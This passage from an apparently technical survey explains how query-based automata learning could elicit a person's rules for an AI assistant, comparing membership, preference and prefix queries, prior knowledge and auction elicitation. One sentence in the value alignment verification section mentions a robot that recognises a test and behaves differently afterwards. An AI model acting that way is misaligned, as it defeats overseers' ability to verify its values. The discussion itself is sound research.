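5. A constraint solver picks outputs that satisfy all the inequalities, and the learner proposes the resulting automaton.
6. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its true output. The learner gives that output to the merged variable and adds the counterexample's prefixes to the table.

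The true output in the last step determines where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls. In the first round of the washing task, the carer calls the empty word, `w`, `m` and `x` equally good. The table then contains a single variable, which the solver can set to either yes or no. If it picks yes, the learner proposes that everything is acceptable. The carer can return the empty word with the verdict "no", which corrects the output without adding a state.

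Hsiung and colleagues prove that every counterexample either leads to a new state or settles the value of an output. The learner starts with one state and no known outputs, so it needs at most *n* + *g* − 1 equivalence queries, or five for the washing task. Its table contains at most

(*n* + *m*(*n* + *g* − 1)) · (*k* + 1) · *n*

different words, and sorting *N* words takes on the order of *N* ln *N* comparisons. If *k* and *g* are constants, the total is of order *mn*² ln(*mn*²).

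The logarithm comes from sorting, and a learner with few outputs could avoid it. Once the carer has confirmed that `wm` is acceptable, the learner can compare every new word with `wm`. "Equally good" means the new word is acceptable, and "`wm` is better" means it is not. On the washing task, with the same table and counterexamples as L*, this takes 43 comparisons, the same as the number of membership queries L* uses. With three grades, one comparison with a tolerable word is also enough to determine any other word's grade.

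But with two outputs, the question "is this as good as `wm`?" is equivalent to a membership query. Comparing may be easier for people than judging, but that advantage probably disappears here, because the carer has to ignore every difference between the words that doesn't affect whether they are acceptable.

A carer who takes such differences into account breaks REMAP's assumptions. Suppose they prefer `wm` to `wxm` because `wm` is quicker, and prefer `wxm` to `m` because `m` is unacceptable. These answers require three different outputs, but only yes and no are available, so the constraint solver finds no solution.

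*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) allows some finer preferences. In its model, the value of a word can be the sum, the discounted sum or the product of numbers attached to the states it passes through, so every `x` could lower the value a little. The learner has to know in advance which formula applies. A comparison now constrains two whole sums, so it is often unclear whether two entries in the table are equal. The learner must guess, and backtrack if the guess fails. It also tests different sets of numbers with repeated equivalence queries, which would be a heavy burden on a person.

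### REMAP's experiments

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP 100 times on each of 14 tasks from two grid worlds. In OfficeWorld an agent does errands such as delivering coffee and mail, and in CraftWorld it collects materials and makes tools from them. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always found the right reward machine, as the theorem guarantees. When they replaced these queries with tests on random words, the share of runs with a fully correct result rose towards 100 per cent as the number of words per test increased.

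The number of comparisons closely followed the formula 0.2114 · *N* ln *N*, where *N* is the number of different words in the table. A table of 1,000 words would therefore take about 1,460 comparisons, and a table of 10,000 words about 19,500. L* would use one membership query per word. The same sorting method takes about 2*N* ln *N* comparisons when all *N* items are distinct, so the constant here is probably small because many words tie by having the same output.

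The teacher in these experiments was a program that ran both words through the correct automaton and compared the outputs. It made no mistakes, never answered that two words were incomparable, and ranked words only by their outputs. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers and more realistic preferences to future work.

### Choosing between the two kinds of question

Shah and colleagues let the learner mix membership and preference queries. The designer assigns a weight to each kind, and the learner tries to keep the total weight of its queries low. In each round, a constraint solver finds up to two automata that fit all the answers so far, along with a few words on which they differ. The learner then picks, from these words, the membership query and the preference query that would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case.

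The learner then chooses between the two questions by weighing the effort each requires against the share of candidates likely to remain after it. It estimates that share in two ways, by assuming the least helpful answer and by averaging the results of earlier questions of the same kind. It gradually relies more on whichever estimate has led to better choices. For example, if a person finds most pairs incomparable, the second estimate soon steers the learner towards membership queries.

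In the main experiment, the robot from the recharging task already knew about the lava and the recharging, and had to learn the rule about drying off. The baseline, L* with a discrimination tree, needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries that the robot's existing knowledge could not answer. The mixed method also used two equivalence queries. It needed fewer than 11 membership queries when each was given four times the weight of a comparison, but it asked more questions in total. Each time Shah and colleagues doubled the weight of a membership query, the learner asked for an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each membership query it avoided.

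At that rate, comparisons save time only if each takes less than half as long as a yes-or-no verdict, even though the person has to read two words instead of one. They also have to be more accurate. If a person gets 5 per cent of verdicts wrong, two comparisons are as likely to include an error as one verdict when the person gets about 2.5 per cent of comparisons wrong.

The exchange rate between comparisons and membership queries also varies widely between rules. Shah and colleagues tested their method on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages often used as a benchmark. The table gives averages for four of them, with a membership query weighted eight times as heavily as a comparison. The last column is calculated from the others.

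| Tomita language | Membership queries without comparisons | Membership queries with comparisons | Comparisons | Comparisons per membership query saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

Language 4 contains every sequence of zeros and ones without three zeros in a row, which seems like a simple rule. Saving ten membership queries on this language took 84 comparisons.

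Unlike yes-or-no verdicts on different words, comparisons can contradict one another, which helps reveal mistakes. If a carer prefers `wm` to `mwm`, `mwm` to `m`, and `m` to `wm`, at least one answer must be wrong. Shah and colleagues' learner detects such cycles and drops conflicting answers. In their test with deliberate errors, it still learned the target but needed more questions as the error rate rose.

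Their teacher was also a program, so neither their experiment nor the one with REMAP provides evidence about whether people find comparisons easier. For the robot task, the program used a randomly generated preference order that was consistent with the correct rule, and it labelled about one pair in ten incomparable.

### Whether people compare more reliably than they label

Shah and colleagues justify their method partly by saying that people are "relatively bad at answering membership queries" and make fewer mistakes when making comparisons. None of the three studies they cite for this asked people for yes-or-no judgments.

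The first is *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019). Shah and colleagues cite it for the claim that preference queries are "comparatively more accurate but less informative than membership queries". But the sentence in the 2019 paper compares preference queries with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Fifteen people trained a robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preference queries. They judged that the robot did the task better after the second method, and many had struggled to steer the arm. But they did not rate the second method as significantly easier, and one participant found the comparison questions tricky to understand.

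In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton et al. (2021) studied judgements of how trustworthy faces look. Seventy-three children and 72 adults either rated 30 faces on a five-point scale or picked the most and least trustworthy from sets of five. Both age groups were more consistent between sessions when they picked from sets. But in each session a face appeared in five sets and received only one rating, so some of the gain may come from averaging. Among the adults, the group's average ratings were more reliable with the scale.

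The third study, *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, is the only one that measured answers against a known truth. Readers judged the sharpness of ten blurred versions of the same chest X-ray. Their agreement with the true sharpness, where 1 is perfect, was 1.0 with pairwise comparisons and 0.83 with ordinary ratings on a ten-point scale. Agreement was 0.99 when the readers ranked the images as part of the rating. This suggests that seeing the images side by side matters more than the form of the question. A learner using membership queries could also show the carer several words at once and ask for a verdict on each.

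More recent studies also favour comparisons, but again over scores rather than yes-or-no answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys assess legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys gave 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 scores based on detailed lists of criteria. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the comparisons and 0.15 for the scores, and comparing took less than half as long as scoring. Individual comparisons, though, favoured the document intended to be better only 67 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the scores. Some of the misses may be honest disagreement about quality. Even so, a learner like REMAP, which treats every answer as correct, would fail with answers like these, although combining many of them can still produce a good ranking.

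In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. Comparisons again did better, with agreement of 0.80 against 0.70 for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage remained when the number of judgements was equal. But the comparisons gave only an order, and an order alone doesn't fix the line between accepted and rejected. To place the order on the five-point rating scale, the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these fixed points, two methods of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them.

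There is less evidence about judging behaviour, which is closer to an assistant's courses of action. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers widely use comparisons because they assume comparing is easier than giving absolute scores. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated short segments of behaviour in simulated control tasks and generally did not find the rating difficult.

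Results about scales may not carry over to yes-or-no verdicts. Someone using a five-point scale has to keep the difference between a 3 and a 4 constant throughout the session, which is a likely source of error. To apply the strict washing rule, the carer only has to check whether anybody handled the medicine and whether a wash came first. A comparison requires the same check on two words, so it could easily be slower and less accurate. Comparisons seem more promising when acceptability is a matter of degree, as in judging whether a room is tidy enough, because a person's standard may drift between questions. The learner still needs some yes-or-no answers to find the standard, and these will be least reliable for rooms close to it.

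## Prior knowledge that reduces the number of questions

The worst-case counts assume that the learner knows only the alphabet, so every regular language with *n* states is still possible. A designer nearly always knows more. Fica and Otop argue that there is a limit to how much better algorithms can help, because the learner always needs enough information to identify one automaton among exponentially many. Prior knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidates.

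If the designer knows that `x` never matters in the washing task, the task effectively has only two events. Domaratzki and colleagues count 56,014 minimal DFAs with four states and two events, compared with 26.6 million with three events, so the minimum number of yes-or-no answers falls from 25 to 16. Knowing how much lookahead is needed to tell the states apart can also reduce the number of questions.

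### Demonstrations and ordinary language

A successful demonstration is a word that the person accepts. For the washing task, watching the carer do `wm` saves only the first counterexample. For the keypad, watching somebody enter the code once is enough if the learner knows that only one code works.

A demonstration can also give more information than a single accepted word. In the recharging task of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, wind sometimes pushes the robot off course. In one demonstration, the robot slips into the water, then detours over a drying tile before it recharges. The detour would be odd if the rule were only to avoid lava and recharge, so it suggests that recharging while wet is unacceptable.

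Their algorithm, L\*LM, combines this kind of reasoning with a description in ordinary language:

1. A language model reads the description and answers membership queries with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner ignores the "unsure" answers and asks about something else.
2. The learner looks for two of the smallest automata that fit all the labels so far, and asks about a word on which they disagree.
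3. A planner works out how somebody following the resulting automaton would probably behave. If the demonstrations look surprising, the algorithm guesses new labels that would make them less so, and the search starts again.

The algorithm keeps the automaton with the lowest score, which is the sum of the automaton's size and the improbability of the demonstrations. The person provides a description and two demonstrations, and answers no membership queries.

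The experiments used Mixtral-8x7B, an early open-weight model that is now long out of date. When the learner asked the model no questions, it never found an automaton from the demonstrations that scored as well as the correct one. With up to 32 questions per round, it found the correct automaton in many runs, and in others it found one that was almost indistinguishable from it in the grid used. Even when the description contained all the rules, the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly helped, because it otherwise tended to invent an answer when the description didn't cover the case.

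This method assumes that the demonstrator takes the easiest route that the rule allows, so a carer who leaves the room to answer the phone before giving the medicine might teach the learner a rule about phones. The method also inherits the language model's mistakes, although newer models and better prompts reduce them.

In more recent work, Roy and Huang make more limited use of language. Their learner can ask what kind of error its hypothesis contains, such as a missing event or a wrong order, or which events are involved and how they should be related. The person answers with a hint but still labels the sequences. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 per cent, which is small compared with some of the savings below.

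### Words that must have the same verdict

Fica and Otop let the designer give the learner rewriting rules, which they call advice. Each rule lets the learner replace one string of events with another, anywhere in a word, without changing whether the word is accepted. For example, "`x` never matters" becomes a rule that lets the learner delete any `x`.

Before the learner asks a membership query, it rewrites the word until no rule applies and checks whether it already has a verdict on the result. Once the carer has accepted `wm`, the learner also has the verdicts on `wxm`, `xwm` and `xxwxmx`. Each word must reach the same final form whatever order the learner applies the rules in. Advice can also refute a hypothesis before the person sees it. If two words are equivalent under the rules but the hypothesis accepts only one of them, one of the two must be a counterexample, and a single membership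 query shows which.

In the washing task, deleting `x` reduces the count for each method by about 40 per cent:

| Method | Membership queries without advice | With "`x` never matters" |
|---|---|---|
| L* with all prefixes | 43 | 25 |
| Table with one suffix per counterexample | 29 | 17 |
| Discrimination tree with binary search | 21 | 12 |
| L# | 19 to 21 | 11 or 12 |

The carer still answers three equivalence queries, because none of the hypotheses ever treated `x` as important.

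Two more rules are true of this task. Washing twice in a row is the same as washing once, and likewise for handling the medicine. With all three rules, the discrimination-tree learner asks about only five words: the empty word, `w`, `m`, `wmw` and `mw`. At half a minute each, the questions take two and a half minutes instead of more than ten.

The savings in Fica and Otop's experiments depended heavily on the type of advice. Advice that immediately repeating a particular event has no further effect reduced membership queries by only 5 per cent on average, and sometimes increased them because the learner happened to receive less useful counterexamples. Advice worked much better for systems made of two independent parts, where an event from one part can be swapped with an event from the other without changing the outcome. For one such system with 924 states, membership queries fell from 3.7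 million to 1.3 million, and equivalence queries from 268 to 4. Household rules may often have this structure, since the order of a laundry event and a kitchen event rarely matters.

The advice can also be a one-way implication. For example, adding a wash to an acceptable course of action never makes it unacceptable, but it may make an unacceptable one acceptable. Such statements are easier for a designer to get right, but the learner needs more computation to use them because it may have to compare a new word with every word it has already asked about.

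### Rules learned from an earlier task

An assistant that has learned one carer's rule can use it as a starting point for learning the next carer's. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) calls the old automaton a reference model. The assistant can use it to find histories that may lead to different states and continuations that may tell those states apart.

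Suppose the new carer has the same rule as the old one. The learner can try the old continuations `m` and `wm` immediately, so it finds all four states without a counterexample. It makes 23 membership queries, two more than a discrimination tree needs from scratch, because it has to query `wm` and `mwm` instead of receiving them as counterexamples. But the carer judges only one whole rule, the correct one, instead of three.

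Older methods reused histories as well as continuations, but reusing histories fails if the new task starts in a different state. If the next carer always arrives with clean hands, the empty history leads to "washed", and the old histories no longer lead to the same states as before. Kruger and colleagues therefore match states by behaviour. Their learner pairs each state it has found with the reference model state that agrees with it on the largest share of the observed outputs, then tries the continuations that were useful for that reference state.

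They tested this on six models of real systems that they altered in 14 ways, using the original models as references. For one kind of alteration, the number of events sent to the systems fell from 101.7 million with ordinary L# to 1.2 million. These totals include the tests that replace equivalence queries. Much of the saving probably comes from needing fewer of these tests, since every state found using the reference makes a search for a counterexample unnecessary.

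The worst-case guarantee actually gets worse. If the reference model has *o* states, the bound on membership queries is of order

*kn*² + *kno* + *no*² + *n* log *m*,

because the learner may follow up every false suggestion. With *n* = *o* = 20 and *k* = 10, the first three terms add up to 16,000, compared with 4,000 for *kn*² alone. A poor reference can be costly in practice too. On models that combined an original with a randomly altered copy, one experiment took 7.2 million events with the original as the reference and 212.1 million with the altered copy. With both references it took 3.2 million.

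### Failures that cannot be undone

Nothing can make up for handling the medicine with unwashed hands, so the strict carer has no reason to judge `mw`, `mm` or `mwwm` once they have seen `m`. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* applies this idea to systems that keep returning an error after the first one. The learner never explores what comes after the first error.

A person could give the same information by answering "ruined" instead of a plain "no". On the washing task, the learner first asks about the empty word, `w`, `m` and `x`, and hears "ruined" for `m`. That answer reveals the state "violated" and all three of its transitions. The carer then gives the counterexample `wm`, and the learner needs eight more membership queries to place the remaining histories. In total, the learner uses 12 membership queries and two equivalence queries, while a discrimination tree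 with ordinary answers uses 21 and three. If the learner also knows that `x` never matters, it needs seven membership queries.

The designer may also be able to list irreversible mistakes in advance. In the paper's terms, such a list is sound if every word it rules out leads to an error, and complete if it rules out every word that does. A list that says "any handling before the first wash" is both. From this list, the learner can tell without asking any questions that "washed" and "not washed" are different states, since `m` is an irreversible mistake in one but not the other. The learner then needs nine membership queries and no counterexamples, although the designer has already written down half of the carer's rule.

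The reduction was much larger on industrial models. With a sound and complete list, the learner found all 115 states of the biggest model using 8,368 events on average. By the limit of a million events, L# had found only 27 states, and a version that only stopped at errors had found 73. Complete lists are rarely available for network protocols, but the researchers could write sound, cautious ones from a public specification.

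### Asking whether a word can still be completed

A parser, a program that checks whether an input has the right form, often reports the point at which no continuation could make the input valid. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* uses this information in a separate kind of question, the prefix query. The teacher answers that the word belongs to the language, that it doesn't but some continuation of it does, or that neither the word nor any continuation does.

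The paper's algorithm, PL\*, is a version of L* that fills in the table for every extension of a hopeless word without asking. On the washing task it needs 21 prefix queries, while L* needs 43 membership queries. An optimised version also saves an equivalence query by giving the hopeless words their own state before a counterexample requires it.

In the keypad example, prefix queries let the learner find the code one key at a time, with at most four questions for each of the eight positions. The learner therefore needs at most 32 questions instead of 390,625.

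The paper proves that PL\* always asks fewer questions than L* if some words are hopeless. Some languages have no hopeless words, and the answers then contain no more information than yes or no. The lenient carer's rule is an example, because any course of action becomes acceptable if somebody washes and then handles the medicine.

LCA, an older algorithm that the paper describes, goes further and asks for a shortest way to complete the word. In the washing task, the carer would answer "wash, then handle the medicine" for the empty word, "handle the medicine" for `w`, "nothing" for `wm` and "impossible" for `m`. These four answers identify the four states, so ten questions are enough and the first hypothesis is correct. According to the paper, this question is unlikely to have practical uses, since parsers can't answer it. A person probably can, at least for simple tasks, because "what is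 still missing?" is an ordinary question.

The table shows what each kind of knowledge does to the washing task, for a learner that asks only what it needs to place each history:

| What the learner knows or hears | Membership queries | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the alphabet | 21 | 3 |
| `x` never matters | 12 | 3 |
| `x` never matters, nor does repeating an event immediately | 5 | 3 |
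| An earlier carer's rule, which happens to be the same | 23 | 1 |
| The carer says when a word is ruined | 12 | 2 |
| The carer says when a word is ruined, and `x` never matters | 7 | 2 |
| A complete list of irreversible mistakes | 9 | 1 |
| The carer gives a shortest way to finish | 10 | 1 |

### When the prior knowledge is wrong

If the learner uses prior knowledge only to choose its questions, a mistake in that knowledge wastes some of the person's time but does not change the result. Learners use reference models this way, and Roy and Huang's learner can do the same with hints, using them only to decide which candidates to compare first. Incorrect hints used this way never prevented it from identifying the target.

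Prior knowledge is dangerous when a learner uses it to answer questions in the person's place. One of Fica and Otop's examples is the assumption that adding events to an acceptable word never makes it unacceptable. A designer might well think this is true of the washing task, since extra washes and extra `x` events do no harm. But adding `m` at the start of `wm` gives `mwm`, which the strict carer rejects. A learner that makes this assumption is told that `wm` is acceptable, infers that `mwm` is too, and never asks about it. After only eight membership queries, it proposes the lenient rule. The assumption has kept it from finding the state "violated", but the low query count makes the learning look successful.

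If the carer replies with `mwm`, the contradiction shows that either the assumption or one of the answers is wrong. The learner must then be able to drop the assumption, or it can never learn the strict rule. If the carer approves the lenient rule instead, nothing later in the process will correct the mistake.

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* measured how often this kind of mistake remains in the final model. When the researchers redirected four transitions in a correct list of errors, a learner that treated the list as sound returned a wrong model in 56 per cent of runs. With lists that a program had inferred from random logs, the figure was 87 per cent. The learner did not report a problem in any of these runs. Another version of the algorithm treats the list as suggestions and keeps the ordinary guarantee of a correct result however bad the list is.

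A hasty "ruined" does the same damage. If a lenient carer says it about `m` without thinking of a later wash, the answer counts as a "no" for every word that starts with `m`, which is a third of all words of any given length. An ordinary "no" would have been correct and would have applied only to `m` itself.

Random tests can catch such mistakes only if the learner puts the test words to the person. If it looks up each word in its advice first, it will get the same lenient answer on `mwm` however many times it tests. Putting five random ten-event words directly to the carer gives a 93 per cent chance of finding the error in the washing example, though five words from ordinary days would almost certainly miss it. A designer who doubts a particular assumption would do better to have the learner ask the carer about a word that the assumption alone decides, such as `mwm`.

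## What the bounds say about eliciting preferences for AI systems

Preference elicitation means learning what someone wants by asking them questions. Researchers connected it to query learning in the early 2000s while designing auctions for goods that people want in combination.

### Auctions and preference networks

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, such as a left shoe and a right shoe. The auctioneer wants to divide the items to maximize their total value to the bidders. Twenty items form more than a million bundles, so the auctioneer can't ask bidders to value every bundle and has to choose which questions to ask.

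Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, point out that a value query, which asks how much a bidder would pay for one bundle, is a membership query whose answer is an amount of money. They call equivalence queries "quite unnatural" in auctions. Demand queries, in which the auctioneer sets prices and asks what the bidder would buy, are more usual.

Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, use demand queries in place of equivalence queries. Their auctioneer keeps a hypothesis about each bidder's values, works out the best division of the items under these hypotheses, and quotes prices at which every bidder should be content with their share. If a bidder prefers another bundle, the hypothesis about that bidder is wrong. Suppose the auctioneer believes that a bidder values a kettle at £10 and the kettle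 with a tray at £12. At prices of £6 and £9, the bidder should prefer the kettle alone, for a gain of £4 instead of £3. If the bidder chooses both, the tray must add more than £3 to the value of the kettle, so at least one of the believed values is wrong, and the auctioneer can find out which with two value queries.

Any learner that needs only polynomially many membership and equivalence queries can run an auction with polynomially many value and demand queries. For example, a bidder may want any one of five particular bundles from 20 items. A learner can identify all five, with their values, using six equivalence queries and at most 100 membership queries. To find each one, it starts with a bundle that it has undervalued and removes items one at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the value unchanged.

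This result depends on the auctioneer quoting a separate price for every bundle. Blum and colleagues prove that if the auctioneer can price only single items, preferences of this kind can take exponentially many questions to learn. The bundle prices contain almost the same information as the hypothesis, so studying them may be no easier for a bidder than studying an automaton is for a carer.

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) applies membership and equivalence queries to preferences that depend on one another. In its example, a domestic robot picks Susan's evening clothes. She prefers black to white for both her jacket and her trousers, and she prefers a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they don't. A conditional preference network represents this with six rules and two links, which run from the jacket and the trousers to the shirt. In a membership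 query, the learner asks whether one outfit is better than another. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a whole network is right.

If the network has no cycles and every counterexample compares two outfits that differ in one item, the learner needs at most one equivalence query per rule and per link, plus a final one. It also needs ⌈log₂ *a*⌉ membership queries per link, where *a* is the number of attributes. With Susan's six attributes, that makes nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. With 1,000 attributes, most of them irrelevant to her, the number of equivalence queries would stay at nine and the number of membership queries would rise to only 20.

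| | Automata | Auctions | Preference networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner wants to know | Which words are acceptable | Who should get which items | Which outcomes are better than which |
| Question about a single case | Is this word acceptable? | What would you pay for this bundle? | Is this outcome better than that one? |
| Check of the hypothesis | Is this automaton right? | At these prices, would you rather have something else? | Is this network right? |

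These results show that the theory can treat human preferences as a mathematical object. The bounds for automata also predict how many questions an AI system has to ask a real person only if five premises hold. The person's intent must be regular over an alphabet the learner knows, and *n* must be small. The person's answers must exist before the questions are asked and stay fixed. The learner must need the exact rule, and there must be some check that exposes the learner's errors.

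### A regular rule over a known alphabet

Most non-regular cases become regular once somebody sets a limit, such as a maximum number of guests. The assumption that the learner knows the right events is harder to defend. A carer who insists on clean hands may or may not count sanitising gel as washing, and the designer who chose the event `w` may never have thought about gel. Viappiani helped develop an elicitation method for features that users define. The system asks about the definition as well as the user's preferences, and learns the definition only as far as the decision requires.

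If a cautious designer includes every event that could matter, an automaton takes many questions to learn, because each event needs a transition from every state. A four-state rule over 1,000 events has 4,000 transitions, and even one question about each would take 33 hours at half a minute per answer. Susan's robot avoids this by ignoring an attribute until one of her corrections shows that it matters. An automata learner could similarly treat all unfamiliar events as `x` and split `x` only when two answers conflict, although it would then have to work out whether the conflict was due to a mistake or a missing event.

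The premise is also easier to accept if the automaton doesn't have to represent everything the person wants. Chen and colleagues mention using a learned automaton as a safety shield, which blocks forbidden actions while another system chooses what to do. A shield for the medicine rule has to represent hands and medicine, but not the carer's taste in music.

### A small number of states

The evidence for small automata comes mostly from tasks that researchers wrote by hand. An assistant that works in a home all day has to follow many rules at once, and combining them can multiply the number of states.

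The robot can instead learn the rules separately. Shah and colleagues rely on the fact that any two DFAs can be combined into one that enforces both, so a robot can start with a rule it already has and learn only the new one. This could reduce *kn*² for the earlier task with three pairs of colours. As a single rule, the task has 27 states and six events, so *kn*² is 4,374. Three separate rules with three states each give 3 × 54 = 162 in total.

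The saving depends on the person judging each course of action one aspect at a time, for instance by saying that the red and green part was fine but the blue part went wrong. If they give only an overall verdict, the learner can't tell from a "no" which rule was broken.

### Answers that exist before the question

In the theory, the person has a verdict on `mwm` before being asked. But people often work out what they want while answering, and the wording and order of the questions can influence the result. An undecided carer who has just rejected `m` might accept `mwm` because it at least includes washing. The same carer might reject `mwm` as careless if asked about it straight after `wm`.

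This has little effect on the query counts. The imaginary teacher in the lower-bound proofs has no fixed target either, and L* still finishes within its usual limit with such a teacher, as long as all the answers fit some automaton with *n* states. A carer who decides about `mwm` only when asked, and sticks to that decision, is just as easy to learn from as one who decided years ago.

The result means something different here, because the learner's choice of questions helped create the rule it reports as the carer's intent. A different order of questions could have produced a different rule, and both runs would be complete successes under the theory. No bound on the number of questions can reveal this, because each run is internally consistent.

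The objection is weak for some rules. If a doctor has told the carer what to do about unwashed hands, the answer already exists. For other rules, the learner can ask about the important words again in another session, in a different order and among different words. If the carer's answer changes, it is better to record "don't know" than either answer. The bounds don't count these repeat questions, but they are needed only for the few words on which the remaining candidates disagree.

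### Exact identification as the goal

An auctioneer can often stop asking questions long before learning everything about the bidders' preferences. If a collector will pay £100 for a complete set but at most £50 for anything less, and the only other bidder will pay at most £50 for the whole set, the collector should get everything. The auctioneer doesn't need to know exactly what either bidder would pay for smaller bundles.

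Blum and colleagues prove that the difference can be enormous. In their example, two bidders share a number of items. Each is satisfied with any bundle that has at least a certain number of items, except for one particular bundle of exactly that size. With 32 items, finding that exception can take more than 565 million value queries. Finding the best division takes nine:

1. Binary search finds the first bidder's required number of items in six questions.
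2. Two more questions are enough to find two different bundles of that size that satisfy the first bidder, because at most one bundle of that size is the exception.
3. The last question is whether the second bidder would be satisfied with what is left over from the first of these bundles. If so, the auctioneer chooses that division. If not, the auctioneer chooses the other bundle.

The final step works because a "no" has only two possible causes. Either the leftovers are too few, so no division satisfies both bidders, or they are the second bidder's exception, which the other bundle avoids.

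An assistant is often in a similar position. If it needs only one acceptable way to give the medicine, it can ask about words from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length, and it reaches `wm` at the eighth question. L# takes 19 to 21 membership queries and three equivalence queries to learn the whole rule. An assistant that has narrowed the candidates to the strict and the lenient rule can also stop, since both accept `wm`.

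Viappiani's method decides such cases by minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best alternative. For each choice, the system finds the highest regret possible under any preference and definition that still fits the answers, then picks the choice for which this is lowest. Washing first has no regret under either rule. The question about `mwm` is worth asking only when somebody has already touched the medicine with unwashed hands and the assistant has to decide what to do next.

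So how many questions the weaker goal saves depends on what the assistant will encounter. If other people can interfere at any point, it needs to know the right continuation from every state, which is nearly the whole rule. In the keypad example, the only difficulty is finding one acceptable word. Blum and colleagues give a similar example, an auction of 400 items in a 20-by-20 grid. One bidder wants any complete row and the other any complete column. Rows and columns can't satisfy both, because every row crosses every column. Coin flips then divide the items into two further bundles, one that would satisfy the first bidder and one that would satisfy the second. Finding this division takes more than half a million value queries on average, even though the auctioneer needs only one good division.

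Regret also weights rare mistakes differently from a PAC guarantee, under which a wrong verdict on `mwm` counts the same as one on a harmless word. A designer who cares about regret would test the dangerous cases first, even if they are rare.

### A check that exposes errors

People are bad at checking formal rules, so the counterexamples have to come from another source. Koriche and Zanuttini suggest everyday use. In their example, Susan comes home late, finds the outfit her robot has chosen, changes one item if she doesn't like it, and leaves. Her change is a counterexample, and the robot asks a few questions about it the next morning. Two questions are enough for it to discover that her choice of shirt depends on the trousers. Since each counterexample reveals a new rule or a new link, she has to correct the robot at most eight times.

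Zhang and Fong (2024), in *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework*, describe a similar check for computer permissions. They count queries to measure how much thinking an administrator has to do when new people and devices join an organisation. One kind of query represents deciding whether one user may do one thing to one resource. A second kind represents releasing the policy and collecting the errors found by staff, by experts or through experience. Grouping similar users saves no work if the administrator still considers every permission separately. But the administrator has considerably less thinking to do overall if they guess that a newcomer belongs in an existing group and commit to repairing any errors that turn up.

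Learning from use works well for wrongly denied permissions, because the person who can't open a file will complain, but a wrongly granted permission may go unnoticed. Zhang and Fong's model optimistically assumes that a release reveals every error among the users and resources known so far. Learning from use also works poorly when a mistake can't be undone, as with the patient's medicine.

An assistant can reduce this risk by announcing its next action and waiting for an objection. This resembles a demand query, since the person looks at one proposal and says whether they would prefer something else. But like complaints about the assistant's work, announcements don't reveal permitted actions that the assistant wrongly believes are forbidden.

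### Other ways of counting

**Testing a finished system.** Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how many questions it takes to check whether a robot already has the right values. They compare the check to a driving test. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach the green square of an island without falling into the water, and two questions are enough:

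- Would it rather finish than wander over more white squares?
- Would it rather cross white squares than blue ones?

This proof assumes that the robot always maximises its reward, which is a weighted sum of features it shares with the tester. In a more idealised setting, the tester can build any test environment and see the robot's complete plan for it. Two such tests are then enough to cover infinitely many environments, whereas the number needed to learn the robot's reward grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

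These figures count the questions put to the robot, assuming the tester already knows their own values. When Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption in a driving simulation, the system first had to ask the tester for preferences. One perfect test had six questions, but the system selected them from 100 preferences supplied by a simulated person. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72 per cent of the time. Verification therefore saves effort mainly when many robots must pass the same test. A robot that recognises the test and behaves differently afterwards would violate the assumption that its answers reveal its values.

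**Reaching agreement.** Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts the bits that people and AI systems must exchange before their estimates of several objectives are close. For *M* objectives, *N* participants and a tolerance of ε, there are cases in which any method needs at least on the order of

*MN*² log(1/ε)

bits, even if everybody reasons perfectly. A household of four people and one assistant makes five participants, so this minimum is about six times as high as for one person and an assistant. The automata bounds leave this cost out because they assume a single teacher. If one carer is strict and another lenient, their combined answers may not fit any rule.

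Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the bound grows only in proportion to *M*, so the conclusion requires *M* to be enormous. The user also doesn't have to supply any bits that a language model has already learned from the trillions of words in its training data.

For one broad class of methods, the minimum number of questions also grows with the number of possible situations, which is huge if every course of action counts as its own situation. The washing task has about 5.2 billion words of up to 20 events, but the rule sorts them into four states. Assuming that intent is regular with a small *n* removes this growth, which is a good reason to look for structure in what people want before concluding that learning it would take too many questions.

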